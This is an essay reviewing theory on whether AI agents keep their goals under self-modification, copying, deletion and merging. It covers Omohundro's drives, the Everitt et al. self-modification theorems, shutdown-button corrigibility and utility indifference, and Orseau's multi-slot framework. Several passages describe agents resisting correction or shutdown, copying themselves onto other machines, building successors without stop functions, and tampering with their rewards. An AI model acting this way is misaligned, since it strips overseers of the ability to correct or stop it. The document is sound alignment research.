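# Copying, Deletion and Merging of AI Agents: Do Their Goals Stay the Same?

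## Why copying and deletion complicate the case for stable goals

Goal stability is an agent's tendency to keep its goal even when it is able to change it. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions by what it expects them to bring about. Theorists usually write its goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome or to every whole history of actions and observations. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of this number, which is the average across the possible outcomes of an action, weighted by their probabilities. A successor is any agent that the first one builds or turns into, including any copy of itself.

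One argument from the late 2000s is that capable agents will protect their goals, because a successor with a different goal would serve the current one poorly. The argument is about a single agent that rewrites its own program and keeps running, but software agents can also be copied, deleted and merged.

| Operation | What happens | Agents before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | The agent changes its own program and runs on | 1 → 1 |
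| Delete | The agent stops for good, with nothing left to restart | 1 → 0 |
| Move | The agent goes to other hardware and disappears from the old, so that only one exists at any time (cut and paste) | 1 → 1 |
| Copy | A second agent starts up with the same program and memory as the first has at that moment | 1 → 2 |
| Copy-then-delete | After a copy, both versions run for a while, and then one disappears | 1 → 2 → 1 |
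| Split | One agent gives way to two or more, none with a better claim than the rest to be the original | 1 → 2 or more |
| Merge | One agent replaces two and inherits from both | 2 → 1 |

Moving an agent to another machine can leave exactly the same program running there as copying it and then deleting the original. But during a copy-then-delete, two agents exist at once and see different things, and one of them is about to be deleted. Whether an agent has any reason to care about this difference depends on details of its goal that don't matter in the standard argument for stable goals.

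### The argument for goal protection

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) included the case for stable goals in a longer list of "drives", tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system of any design will have unless its designers counteract them. He starts from systems that can change their own software. Such a change affects everything the system does afterwards, so an improvement brings benefits for ever, and a mistake that alters the goal does damage for ever, as judged by the system's current goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist.

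The reasoning is close to a proof. Suppose an agent with utility function U is deciding whether its successor should have U or some other function V. Either way, the successor will have the same options, skill and information. A successor with U takes the option with the highest expected U, while a successor with V takes the option with the highest expected V, which can't have a higher expected U than the first option. Since the agent judges the choice by U, it never gains by switching to V and often loses. For example, if the successor can either put 1,000 books in a library or burn them, an agent that loves books would value a successor that also loves books at 1,000 and one that loves fires at 0.

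This argument assumes that the stored function affects the world only through the successor's choices. Omohundro describes three exceptions, which he attributes to the utility function being a physical thing inside the machine. First, an agent could have the odd goal of maximising the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, in which case its best action is to overwrite the function. Second, the function could take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting parts it never expects to use. Third, in a case he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent could add to its utility function a preference for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, and let its rivals see the function to deter them from attacking. He treats all three as oddities, but the revenge case seems less odd when an agent has to deal with others who can read its program, and its own copies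 are the most likely to read it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, the ones an agent has for their own sake. Subgoals should change as the agent learns. His exceptions overlap with Omohundro's, but he adds agents that have reason to please (or to spite) someone who cares what their goals are, and agents whose final goal is about which goals to have, such as becoming compassionate. People fairly often make choices that they expect to change their own final goals. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake later.

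A real system may also not have a utility function to protect. Omohundro thinks advanced systems will come to act as if they had one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off by its own standards. Bostrom, writing about the parallel case of incoherent beliefs, doubts that this pressure is very strong. An agent loses little by leaving some incoherence in place if it refuses to bet or expects to meet no clever bookmaker. Bostrom seems right about this, so the argument for goal protection is best read as applying only to agents that have a utility function and plan by it.

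### Approving of a successor like oneself

In *Reflective stability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can choose how to build a successor or rewrite itself, it will build only successors that think as it does in that respect. Reflective consistency is a weaker condition in which the agent must approve of building a successor that thinks as it does, but might approve of others too.

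Yudkowsky shows the gap with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility clears a fixed threshold and does not look for the best one. Suppose the threshold is 50, building another satisficer has an expected utility of 60, and building a maximiser, an agent that always looks for the best plan, has an expected utility of 95. The satisficer approves of both plans because both clear the threshold, and its rule does not favour building another satisficer. It is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Building the maximiser is also hard to reverse, because a maximiser offered the same two plans would always choose to build another maximiser. The utility function can stay the same throughout while the way of using it changes, which is why both definitions need the words "in some respect".

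A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an agent with a pointless goal, has a stable goal because it tries to build only other paperclip maximisers. Some agents fail even the weaker test, such as an agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what the act itself causes. If this agent sees that others will inspect its program and treat it accordingly, it will count their reactions among the effects of rewriting the program. It will then approve only of a successor that follows a different decision rule, though that successor can have the same goal.

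A stable goal is not necessarily a good one. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because, by his current values, the resulting deaths would be a very bad outcome. A paperclip maximiser would keep its own goal for the same kind of reason. Many different goals are equally stable in this way, so stability cannot be used to choose among them.

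### Where the argument needs a single successor

The near-proof above has exactly one successor in it, and formal work on self-modification usually makes the same assumption. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give every action two parts:

a_t = (ǎ_t, p_{t+1})

Here ǎ_t is what the agent does to the world at step t, and p_{t+1} names the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will use at the next step. A variant of the model replaces the policy with a utility function u_{t+1}. They use this model to prove that an agent keeps its goal, in effect, if it foresees what self-modification will do and judges the result by its current utility function. But in either version, each action picks exactly one policy or one utility function. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to join a project on the subject,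 says that theorists usually imagine the predecessor and the successor as the same agent at different times.

Deletion leaves no successor, so there is no new goal to compare with the old one. Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off because it would then win no more games. This reasoning holds if nobody else would play those games. But suppose the robot has a copy on another machine, 100 games are scheduled, and either robot could play all of them equally well. Deleting one robot would then lose no wins, though deleting both would lose them all. (If the number of games were unlimited, each robot would add its own wins, and deleting one would lose half.) A copy also makes it more likely that the games get played. If each machine has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that the games go unplayed is 10% with one robot and 1% with two. Omohundro expects the chess robot to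 break into other machines and copy itself. So the reasoning that predicts goal protection also predicts copying, which creates a situation the one-successor proof does not cover.

Bostrom comes nearest to the problem when he discusses software that can switch bodies or make exact duplicates of itself. He writes that for such an agent, preserving one particular implementation or physical object "need not be an important instrumental value", and he considers keeping the goal in a sense more fundamental than survival. Where agents also trade memories and skills, he suggests that for some purposes it might be better to distinguish them as "teleological threads", by their final values instead of their bodies or memories. This works well for the chess robots, which would be one thread on two machines. It is less clear how to classify two copies of a robot whose goal is to have its own battery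 charged, because they run the same program but their goals concern different batteries.

Even when a goal doesn't depend on who holds it, a second successor creates a problem for the proof. The proof assumes that a successor takes "the option with the highest expected U", but with two successors, the value of each one's options depends on what the other does. Suppose two libraries are on fire, one with 600 books and one with 400, and each agent has time to save one library. A single agent that wants to save as many books as possible goes to the larger library and saves 600. Two exact copies with the same information, running a deterministic program, will both go there and still save only 600, although two agents could have saved 1,000. The copies can do better by choosing at random. If each goes to the larger library with probability 0.6, they save 760 books on average, which is the most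 they can achieve with any shared probability. An original that could plan ahead would want one copy at each fire, and a simple way to get that is to give one copy the narrower goal of saving the smaller library. Here an agent that cares only about books has a reason to build a successor whose goal differs from its own.

A merged agent has two predecessors, and each has the standard reason to protect its goal. If the goals conflict, the merged agent cannot keep both in full.

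Philosophers considered one person becoming two long before anyone could copy an agent. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into the body of one of his two brothers, assuming that half a brain can sustain a mental life. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his past. He can hardly be both of them, since they may live separate lives and never meet again, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Yet if only one transplant had worked, most people would say that he had survived, and it would be strange if a second success turned survival into death. Parfit concluded that what matters in such a case is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character over time, rather than identity. A person can be psychologically continuous with two people at once. Parfit's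 view concerns what people have reason to care about, so it does not by itself predict the behaviour of an artificial agent, whose utility function may be about one particular machine or only about chess. But the question "which of them will be me?" may have no answer for such an agent either, and it still has to decide whether to make the copy.

### Four questions about a copy's goal

Whether a copy "has the same goal" involves four questions: whether the text of the goal is the same, whether the text means the same thing, whether the original would approve of making the copy, and whether the two stay alike afterwards. For a single agent that keeps running in one place, the answers rarely differ, because "my battery" keeps referring to the same battery and there is no second agent to diverge from. After copying, the answers can differ, since the same words can refer to a different battery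 for each agent and the two agents can change in different ways.

The text is whatever the machine stores, such as a formula, a piece of code or a sentence in English. An exact copy has the same text by definition, so the only doubt is whether the copy is exact.

A copied goal can keep its wording but change its meaning. If the goal contains a term like "I", "here" or "my reward", which philosophers call indexical, its meaning depends on which agent holds it. A perfect copy of an egoist, for example, cares about itself rather than the original. Keeping the same goal can also require changing its wording. If someone moves a robot with the goal "paint this room" from room 12 to room 14, they will have to change the text to "paint room 12" for the robot to keep pursuing its original goal.

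Of the four, reflective consistency and reflective stability concern only approval, and they don't fully settle it. An agent that keeps running unchanged and refuses to make copies never builds a successor that thinks differently, so it counts as reflectively stable. But this doesn't tell us how it would rank a world with two of it against a world with one. An agent may also disapprove of a copy that shares its goal, because the copy may use more electricity than its work is worth or go to the same burning library as the original.

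Copies start with the same program and memory but then receive different inputs, so whether they stay alike depends on what happens to them. If the program learns, each copy will learn different things, and damage or outside interference may affect only one of them. The original has to forecast all of this before it can approve being copied. A chess robot that would gladly be copied for an afternoon of games might refuse if the copy were going to run out of its sight for ten years.

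## When a self-modifying agent keeps its goal, and when its new agents do not

Omohundro's argument applies only to an agent that foresees the effects of changing its goal and judges them by its current goal. An agent may not realise that a change to its program will change its later actions, or it may judge its future by whatever goal it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues defined a value function for each case and proved which of these functions keep the agent working well by its original goal. A value function scores an action by the utility the agent expects from then on.

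### Three ways to judge a new goal

At each step the agent takes an action, receives a percept (whatever the environment sends back) and collects a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of each later step, so the agent can collect at most 1/(1−γ) over an endless future. As before, the agent also chooses its next utility function with each action, and it can choose any function. Let h be the history so far, h′ the same history with the new action and percept added, u_t the current utility function and π the current policy. Q is the value of an action, V the value of the future after it, and E an average over possible percepts.

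- Hedonistic: Q(h, a_t) = E[ u_{t+1}(h′) + γ·V^π(h′) ]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a_t) = E[ u_t(h′) + γ·V^π(h′) ]
- Realistic: Q(h, a_t) = E[ u_t(h′) + γ·V^{π_{t+1}}(h′) ]

The hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have after that step. The ignorant and realistic agents judge all future steps by their present utility function, u_t. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy π will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself, while the realistic agent correctly expects the new policy π_{t+1} to choose them.

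Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that each step is one game, γ is 0.9, and the program averages 0.5 per game while it tries to win. With the new function it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it would move at random and average 0.1 per game, as scored by the original function. The current game goes the same way whether or not the program submits the command.

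| Agent | Value of keeping the old function | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5 | 1/(1−0.9) = 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 | Keeps the old function |

Switching is worth 1.4 by the original goal, and only the realistic agent values it correctly. The hedonistic agent wants to switch. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its empty reward, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent doesn't seek the change but has no reason to avoid it, so it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

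### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

The theorem for realistic agents shows that if the initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy the agent later installs will act just as well, judged by the original utility function u_1.

The proof works forward through time. Suppose the policy in charge at step t picks the best action by u_1, but this action installs a new policy that would do worse than the original after some percept. The new policy can't do better than the original after any other percept, because the original is already optimal there. Since the percept where it does worse has a positive probability, the average utility over all percepts is strictly lower than if the agent had made the same move in the world and kept the original policy. So the action was not the best one, which contradicts the assumption. The new policy must therefore be optimal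 too, and the same reasoning applies to any policy it installs next.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion, but its agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way. This matters because the ignorant agent values leaving itself alone and wrecking itself equally, so it isn't enough to show that one of its optimal policies is harmless.

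The theorem guarantees the quality of the agent's choices but allows its utility function to change. A realistic agent may replace its utility function with one whose values are all half as large, since the same moves are optimal under both. It may also install a policy that would act badly after histories that never arise. The theorem covers only changes to the utility function, so it does not rule out the chess program tampering with the board software to make it report wins.

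An agent that keeps its goal can also lose other things its designers wanted. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. If its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned more about what they value, it will prefer to stop that learning.

### Where a second successor enters the proof

The realistic formula contains one next policy and one continued history. An action that starts two agents would have to specify two policies, π^A and π^B, and the agents' histories would diverge as they received different percepts. The term γ·V^{π_{t+1}}(h′) would then have no single counterpart. The formula needs a further rule for whether the original agent counts A's future, B's future, their sum or something else.

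For some goals, the rule for combining the two histories is obvious. If the goal is to save as many books as possible, the rule adds up the books saved in each history. But the main step of the proof still needs restating, because it replaces the new policy with the original one and relies on this never doing harm. As with the two burning libraries, the value of A's policy depends on what B does, so the proof has to compare pairs of policies. It then shows that an optimal agent installs the best pair available. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a pair of original policies may be a poor choice, even though the original policy is always among the best choices when there is only one successor.

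If each agent's first percept after copying labels it A or B, a single policy can contain a plan for each. An original that foresaw the copying could then leave the same policy in both.

Copying also breaks Everitt and colleagues' assumption that what the agent will see doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. This is reasonable for an edit inside one machine, but a copy is a new object in the world that the original may meet. The problem is worst for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, which weighs all computable environments and maximises expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is more complex than any environment it considers, so it never considers a world that contains a second AIXI, such as a copy of itself. Theorists have proposed versions of AIXI that can reason about agents like themselves. But according to *Formalizing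 Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it is unclear how one of the main versions, reflective AIXI, would treat recursive self-improvement, because it still has unlimited computing power.

### Small errors of choice can grow

The theorem also requires an agent that always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model and dropped this requirement. Their agent is an ε-optimiser, which means that the expected future utility of what it does is at most ε below the best it could achieve. They ask how much an agent that starts out this way may be losing at step t, after it has had many chances to modify itself. The answer is at most

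min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

At step 1, the agent discounts a loss of δ that begins at step t to γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent's total error at step 1 is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The other limit is the largest loss possible.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and that one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In the worst case, the agent takes the good action 66 times, each time installing the next in a prepared series of policies, and the last policy takes the bad action for ever. Discounted to the start, the later losses add up to 0.9^66 × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, so the initial agent still counts as an ε-optimiser even though it gets no reward from step 67 on. An agent may also accept a successor that behaves well except after one very rare percept, because the expected loss is small, but if that percept occurs, the loss may be nearly total.

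Tětek and colleagues also study agents that always choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs about what they will see next. These errors don't grow in this way.

| Imperfection, of size at most ε | Largest loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices below the best | min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) ) | 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, 10 from step 67 |
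| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | about 1.65 at any step |

A wrong discount factor can cause a large loss, but that loss doesn't grow either. An agent that uses 0.9 when 0.95 would be right can lose about 8.5 out of a possible 20. In all these cases, the agent protects its slightly wrong goal or belief as well as a perfect agent would protect the right one. But if its choices are also imperfect, the loss grows exponentially again.

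I think much of the growth comes from the definition's different requirements for the two kinds of agent. An agent that can't modify itself must stay within ε of the best after every history, while a self-modifying agent must meet this standard only at the start, and its successors don't have to meet it. This seems to describe the danger fairly, because an agent that checks its successor with a tolerance of ε has no guarantee that the successor will check the next one as carefully.

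How bad this is depends on why the agent discounts later steps. If its builders really care that much less about those steps, they lose at most ε, measured by what they value. If they added the discount factor only to make planning easier, it understates how much the later losses matter to them. These losses are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do so badly.

Some later work finds that self-modification can go wrong even when an agent makes no mistakes in checking its successors. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), an agent edits itself only if it can prove that the edit will immediately raise its utility. Such an edit may let it use a wider range of models, which fit its existing data better. But if that range can grow without limit, fitting a finite amount of data well no longer shows that a model will work on new cases. A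 series of edits, each with a valid proof, can therefore leave the agent unable to learn reliably. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to correction from outside by arguing that once an agent can no longer learn reliably, a finite number of corrections may not carry over to new situations.

*SAHOO* (2026) measures goal drift over repeated rounds of self-improvement with an index that combines shifts in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution. Its tests cover three types of task, and it leaves the case of several systems improving together for later work. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the theorems as conditional results about idealised agents. It lists as an open question whether language-model systems keep their goals and constraints when they revise their own methods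 of improvement over long sequences of updates.

### A restraint that new agents do not inherit

A realistic agent keeps a bad goal as firmly as a good one, so it will resist people who try to correct it. One response is to make the agent act as if the correction will never come. The ignorant agent does this, since it expects its present policy to continue whatever happens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes an agent of this type, which plans with its current reward function and doesn't try to predict later changes to it. Another response is to compensate the agent for the correction, so that it gains nothing by preventing it. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Stuart Armstrong showed that the two approaches are in a sense equivalent.

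Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied compensation in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a_1, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a final action a_2. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. If the agent simply switched from one to the other, it would usually expect more utility from one of them. It would then try to prevent the button press or to cause it. Utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's, removes the difference with a correction term f:

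U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a_1) if somebody does

f(a_1) = E[U_N | no press; a_1] − E[U_S | press; a_1]

The correction depends only on the first action, so it can't change how the agent ranks its final actions. If the programmers press the button, the agent shuts down. Beforehand, it has no reason to give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

The problem arises when the agent builds something. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose a stop function for the machines would take a little time to write and lower the project's value from 100 to 99. If the programmers press the button and the machines don't stop, U_S is −1,000.

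| | Machines with a stop function | Machines without one |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,100 |
| U_S + f if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves the stop function out because 100 is more than 99 whether or not anyone presses the button. A accident a thousand times worse would not change this, since the correction would grow by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent would not accept even the smallest loss in normal work to ensure that its successors obey a shutdown command.

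In Yudkowsky's terms, this kind of agent is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It approves of a successor with the same restraint, but it approves equally of one without it if both take the same resources to build and run. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, has a reason to preserve its goal, because a successor without that goal would make fewer paperclips. A successor's willingness to shut down matters only if somebody presses the button, and in that case the correction cancels any loss. An exact copy would still have the restraint, but the agent would leave it out of the copy if doing so saved even a little memory.

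Adding shutdown code to an agent works even less well. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent whose utility function mentions only paperclips but whose program also contains a routine that suspends it when someone presses a button. The agent expects the routine to reduce the number of paperclips, so it has a positive reason to delete the routine and isn't even reflectively consistent. According to Arbital, Armstrong's first proposal also has problems when the agent makes a series of decisions and recalculates the correction each time. If the agent's utility function doesn't take the later corrections into account, the agent will disapprove of its own later choices. If the function does take them into account, the agent will behave as though it didn't care about shutting down at all, and won't keep the function.

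The same correction produces a second odd behaviour. Until someone presses the button, the agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and list it among the aims of such methods. But suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this. They consider the failure to pass on the restraint harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

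Changing when the agent receives the compensation doesn't necessarily help. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version in which the agent receives it only after reaching a state where it can be shut down. The agent may then prefer to avoid that state, for instance by turning into an agent without a shutdown button.

### Proposed repairs

Soares and colleagues doubt that it would be enough to penalise the agent for building anything that lacks a shutdown button, because the agent would then have reason to look for something that works like an unrestrained agent without meeting the definition of one. They also see a conflict between two of their own requirements. If the agent has to behave exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button, it can't use any resources to keep its successors stoppable, but if it has to keep them stoppable whatever that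 takes, it may use up its resources checking them again and again.

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which plain indifference is enough for safety. The most important is that whatever the agent does while it expects no shutdown must leave people alert and able to stop everything, including any agents it has built. Indifference does not itself ensure this condition, so it has to be assumed.

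Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) encodes the shutdown behaviour in the agent's reward function. The agent has an incentive to preserve this function, so its successors keep the behaviour too. The argument depends on three formal conditions, suitable physical design and an environment that isn't actively hostile. Encoding the behaviour this way seems to be the right kind of repair, because it gives the agent the same reason to preserve the restraint as it has to preserve its goal.

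Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives the agent an option to refuse updates without penalty, and rewards it as if it had refused even when it accepts. The agent therefore gains nothing by blocking an update, and a small bonus δ for accepting makes that the better choice. The agent considers only its immediate reward, which already includes a prediction of how well the original goal would be met.

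Hudson then extends the method to new agents. An agent would normally hesitate to build a correctable helper, because somebody might later change the helper's goal. So the extended version also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of all its descendants, and again rewards it as if it had refused them. The extended version also subtracts a penalty for creating any agent without the same inheritable restraint, and this penalty is larger than the whole range of possible values. In the construction example, if values run from 0 to 100 and the penalty is 101, unrestrained machines score 100 − 101 = −1 and restrained ones score 99. The agent now chooses the restrained machines and gives up one unit of value, which it would never do under utility indifference.

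The extended theorem assumes a known list of the actions that create unrestrained agents. The list means the agent doesn't need to keep checking its successors, but somebody has to write it. Hudson suggests that for now it could consist of actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. That list would miss an agent that persuades a person to write the program for it. Hudson says the method doesn't reduce performance when nobody requests an update, but the extended version is compared with a goal that already includes the penalty, so the unit lost in the example doesn't count as reduced performance.

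*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) models the creation of new agents with an action called "spawn", which starts a new process from source code, model weights or a prompt. The state of the world includes a list of all running processes. The agent has five separate utilities, weighted to put deference to people first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing its task. Every new agent must meet the same safety conditions, including the condition on the agents it creates. Nayebi ensures this by defining "spawn" to copy the five utilities word for word. Because this inheritance is a rule of the system, the proof doesn't show that an agent free to write its successor differently would choose to copy its utilities.

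Nayebi also proves a bound on the chance that such an agent, having learned its utilities imperfectly, ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The bound holds only if the smallest of three safety margins exceeds a term that grows with γ. By the theorem's definitions, that margin is at most the fourth weight, while the term is more than 8γ/(1−γ) times that weight. The margin can therefore exceed the term only if γ is below 1/9, which makes the agent extremely short-sighted. The bound also multiplies the error by a factor that grows with the number of rounds, and with γ = 0.1 this factor passes a billion after ten rounds. As in the result of Tětek and colleagues, an agent that discounts the future can be almost optimal today and still do great harm later.

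If an attacker rewrites one of the new agents, the inheritance rule no longer offers protection, and the altered agent would have to be inspected. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the safety conditions. Such a program could also decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but an agent could pass the check and misbehave one step later.

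## What an agent's future is when it can be copied

Laurent Orseau's *The Multi-slot Framework* (2014) models an environment that may copy or delete any agent at any step, so an agent can have several successors at once or none. The model lets us write down the value of an action that leads to two successors. It also shows that "maximise future reward", which is clear for a single agent, can mean many different things once the agent has copies.

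### AIMU and AIXI

Orseau started from Marcus Hutter's theory of ideal agents, in which one agent deals with one environment. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o, which includes a reward r(o). Let h be the history so far and μ(o | h, a) the probability that the environment μ returns o. The value of the action is then

V(h, a) = Σ_o μ(o | h, a) · [ r(o) + γ·V(h a o) ]

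The sum runs over the possible observations, and V(h a o) is the value of continuing from the longer history. AIMU is the agent that knows μ and always takes the action with the highest value. It knows how likely each outcome is but not which one will occur, so it can still lose a bet on a die.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) covers the case where the agent doesn't know its environment. Hutter's agent, AIXI, starts by giving every computable environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with K = 10 therefore starts with eight times the weight of one with K = 13. AIXI adjusts the weights as observations come in and takes the action with the highest weighted average value. No other agent does better on average under these weights, though some may do better in a particular environment (Genewein,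 Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*).

Neither agent has to work out which observations will be its own. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without suspecting that the game is running him. The player's future is whatever appears on the screen. With two copies there are two screens, but the formula above includes observations from only one.

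### Slots and copy sets

In Orseau's framework, each agent occupies a numbered slot, which one can picture as a computer or a robot body. A slot is either empty or holds one agent's program and memory. At every step, the environment chooses a copy set for each agent, which lists the slots that will hold its program and memory next. For an agent in slot 3, the operations look like this:

| Operation | Copy set |
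|---|---|
| Stay | {3} |
| Move to slot 5 | {5} |
| Copy to slot 5 | {3, 5} |
| Split between slots 5 and 6 | {5, 6} |
| Delete | empty |

An agent stays in its slot only if its copy set includes that slot. Copying an agent from slot 3 to slot 5 and then deleting the original takes two steps. The first step uses the copy set {3, 5}, which keeps the agent in slot 3 and puts a copy in slot 5. The second uses an empty set for slot 3, which deletes the original. Agents cannot merge because no slot can receive its contents from two others.

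Each step has a fixed order:

1. Every agent produces an action and an updated memory.
2. The environment chooses the copy sets.
3. All copying and deletion happens at once.
4. The environment sends an observation to every occupied slot.

Copying happens after the action and before the observation, so two new copies remember the same last action, but their next observations may differ. The agents don't see their slot numbers, the copy sets or one another's actions, though the environment can include a slot number in an observation. The environment can copy a slot's contents but can't read them.

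Orseau then adds a strong restriction. Whether slot j receives a copy of the agent in slot i, and what that copy observes, may depend only on the history and action of the agent in slot i and on the two slot numbers. Agents therefore can't help, hinder or notice each other, which rules out cases like the two burning libraries.

He made the restriction because of the "grain of truth" problem. An agent that learns by updating probabilities can learn to predict other agents only if it gave their actual behaviour some probability at the start. AIXI gives no probability to a world that contains a second AIXI. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) addressed this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that programs can consult about their own behaviour and that always give mutually consistent answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form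 (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, found that the earlier work had not fully solved the problem in its classic form, and then solved it. But the number of players in these games is fixed, so extending the result to games in which players are copied partway through would need further work.

Interaction between copies would matter a good deal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice will cooperate. Orseau's agents never face such a choice, so his results are simpler but leave out much of what copies would do in practice.

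In the still more general framework of Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, the environment computes the agent and can alter any part of it. The boundary between the two can blur or vanish, so "Who is the agent?" becomes a question within the theory. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* says this framework seems to capture all the problems of an agent inside its world, but doubts that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Slots avoid the problem of identifying the agent by making it obvious how many agents there are and where each one is.

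### Which future counts

Every agent in the framework has exactly one past, because at every step each slot gets its contents from only one earlier slot. An agent now in slot 7, for example, might have passed through slots 8, 2, 3 and 3 again. But the same agent may have many futures, or none.

So which observations should an AIMU agent in slot i count as its own? Orseau lists several answers and considers all of them valid:

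- those in slot 1 only
- those in its present slot, i
- those in the slot whose number is the t-th prime at step t
- those of its first copy
- those of all its copies, perhaps with weights
- those of whichever copies get the lowest reward
- those of every agent with exactly the same history, related or not
- those of every agent that has at some point produced the actions 11011
- those of every agent that shares an ancestor with it

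Some of these are silly, but nothing in the original definition of AIMU excludes them. The choice among them affects how the agent acts. Suppose an agent in slot 2 will have copies in slots 2 and 3 whatever it does. One action will bring rewards of 0 in slot 2 and 10 in slot 3, and the other will bring 4 in each. An agent that averages over its copies takes the first action. One that cares about its present slot, or about its worst-off copy, takes the second. One that cares only about slot 1 is indifferent.

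The difficulty arises because the agent making the choices is also the one being copied. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which entities create other entities and each generates a payoff. But an external controller makes the choices in those systems, and it doesn't have to decide which of the entities it will be.

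### Estimating the slot and weighting the copies

Orseau develops three of the possible answers, assuming that a single agent starts in slot 1. He first needs a way for an agent to estimate where it is, because two copies that have seen the same things can't tell which slot they are in. The probability of being in slot i, given history h, is

P^i(h) = μ(slot i holds an agent with history h) / Σ_j μ(slot j holds an agent with history h)

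If the environment involves no chance, this probability is 1 divided by the number of agents with that history. With two indistinguishable copies, each copy assigns probability 1/2 to each slot.

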